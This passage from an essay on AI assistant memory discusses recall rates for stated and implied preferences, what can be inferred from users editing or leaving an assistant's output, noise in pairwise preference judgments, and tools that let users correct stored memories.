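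In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled 99% of preferences that users stated directly, 80% of those they implied through a pattern of behaviour, and 49% of those they mentioned in passing during another task. A passing mention can still be very good evidence, because someone who mentions her allergy in an email to a friend is probably not trying to influence the assistant. However, every preference in the test was real, so a system could do well by recording everything. A fair test of what to remember would also include details that don't reflect the user's current preferences, such as choices made for guests, abandoned plans and old routines.

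### Learning from what users change

When a user edits an assistant's work, she shows that she prefers her version by enough to justify the effort. If she leaves the work unedited, the assistant learns much less about her preferences. Suppose an assistant ends emails with "Warm regards", and the user is equally likely to be one unit happier with this ending or one unit happier without it. Deleting it takes effort worth two units. Under the noisy-choice rule with β = 1, she deletes it with probability 27% if she dislikes it and 5% if she likes it. If she deletes it, the assistant should be 85% sure that she dislikes it. If she leaves it, the probability that she dislikes it falls only from 50% to 43%. An assistant that counts every unedited email as approval will therefore become far too confident that the user likes its work.

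An edit also doesn't show how widely the preference behind it applies. When Willison told ChatGPT to remove the sign, it could have concluded that he dislikes signs, that he doesn't want to see the name of his town, or that he doesn't want personal details in pictures unless he asks for them. The last seems the most useful guess, but it goes well beyond what one correction shows. It would gain support if he asked to remove a personal detail from a different kind of picture, whereas a request to remove another sign would fit all three. The assistant in the house-building game generalised well from a few removed blocks, but it only had to work out what the player wanted for one house.

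Choosing between two answers provides similar evidence to editing one, and such choices are fairly noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated some of their comparisons three days later and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Edits that take effort probably resemble the stronger preferences, while small changes of wording may not be worth remembering when seen only once.

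Even so, when the researchers trained a model on the clear preferences among these choices, it predicted those of new people 72.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the GPT-5.2 judge. The number of headings and the length of the answer had the most weight in its predictions, followed by whether the memory was relevant. An assistant that learns from the versions people keep could therefore conclude that they approve of how it used their memories when they only prefer longer, tidier answers.

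Users can also edit the memory, and an assistant can learn from the edit which error it made. ChatGPT lets people correct its summary or select "Don't mention this again", which makes the information come up less without deleting its source. Khemani could correct the summary to remove the trip to Turkey. Willison might prefer "Don't mention this again" for the pelicans, since he likes them but doesn't want them in his work.
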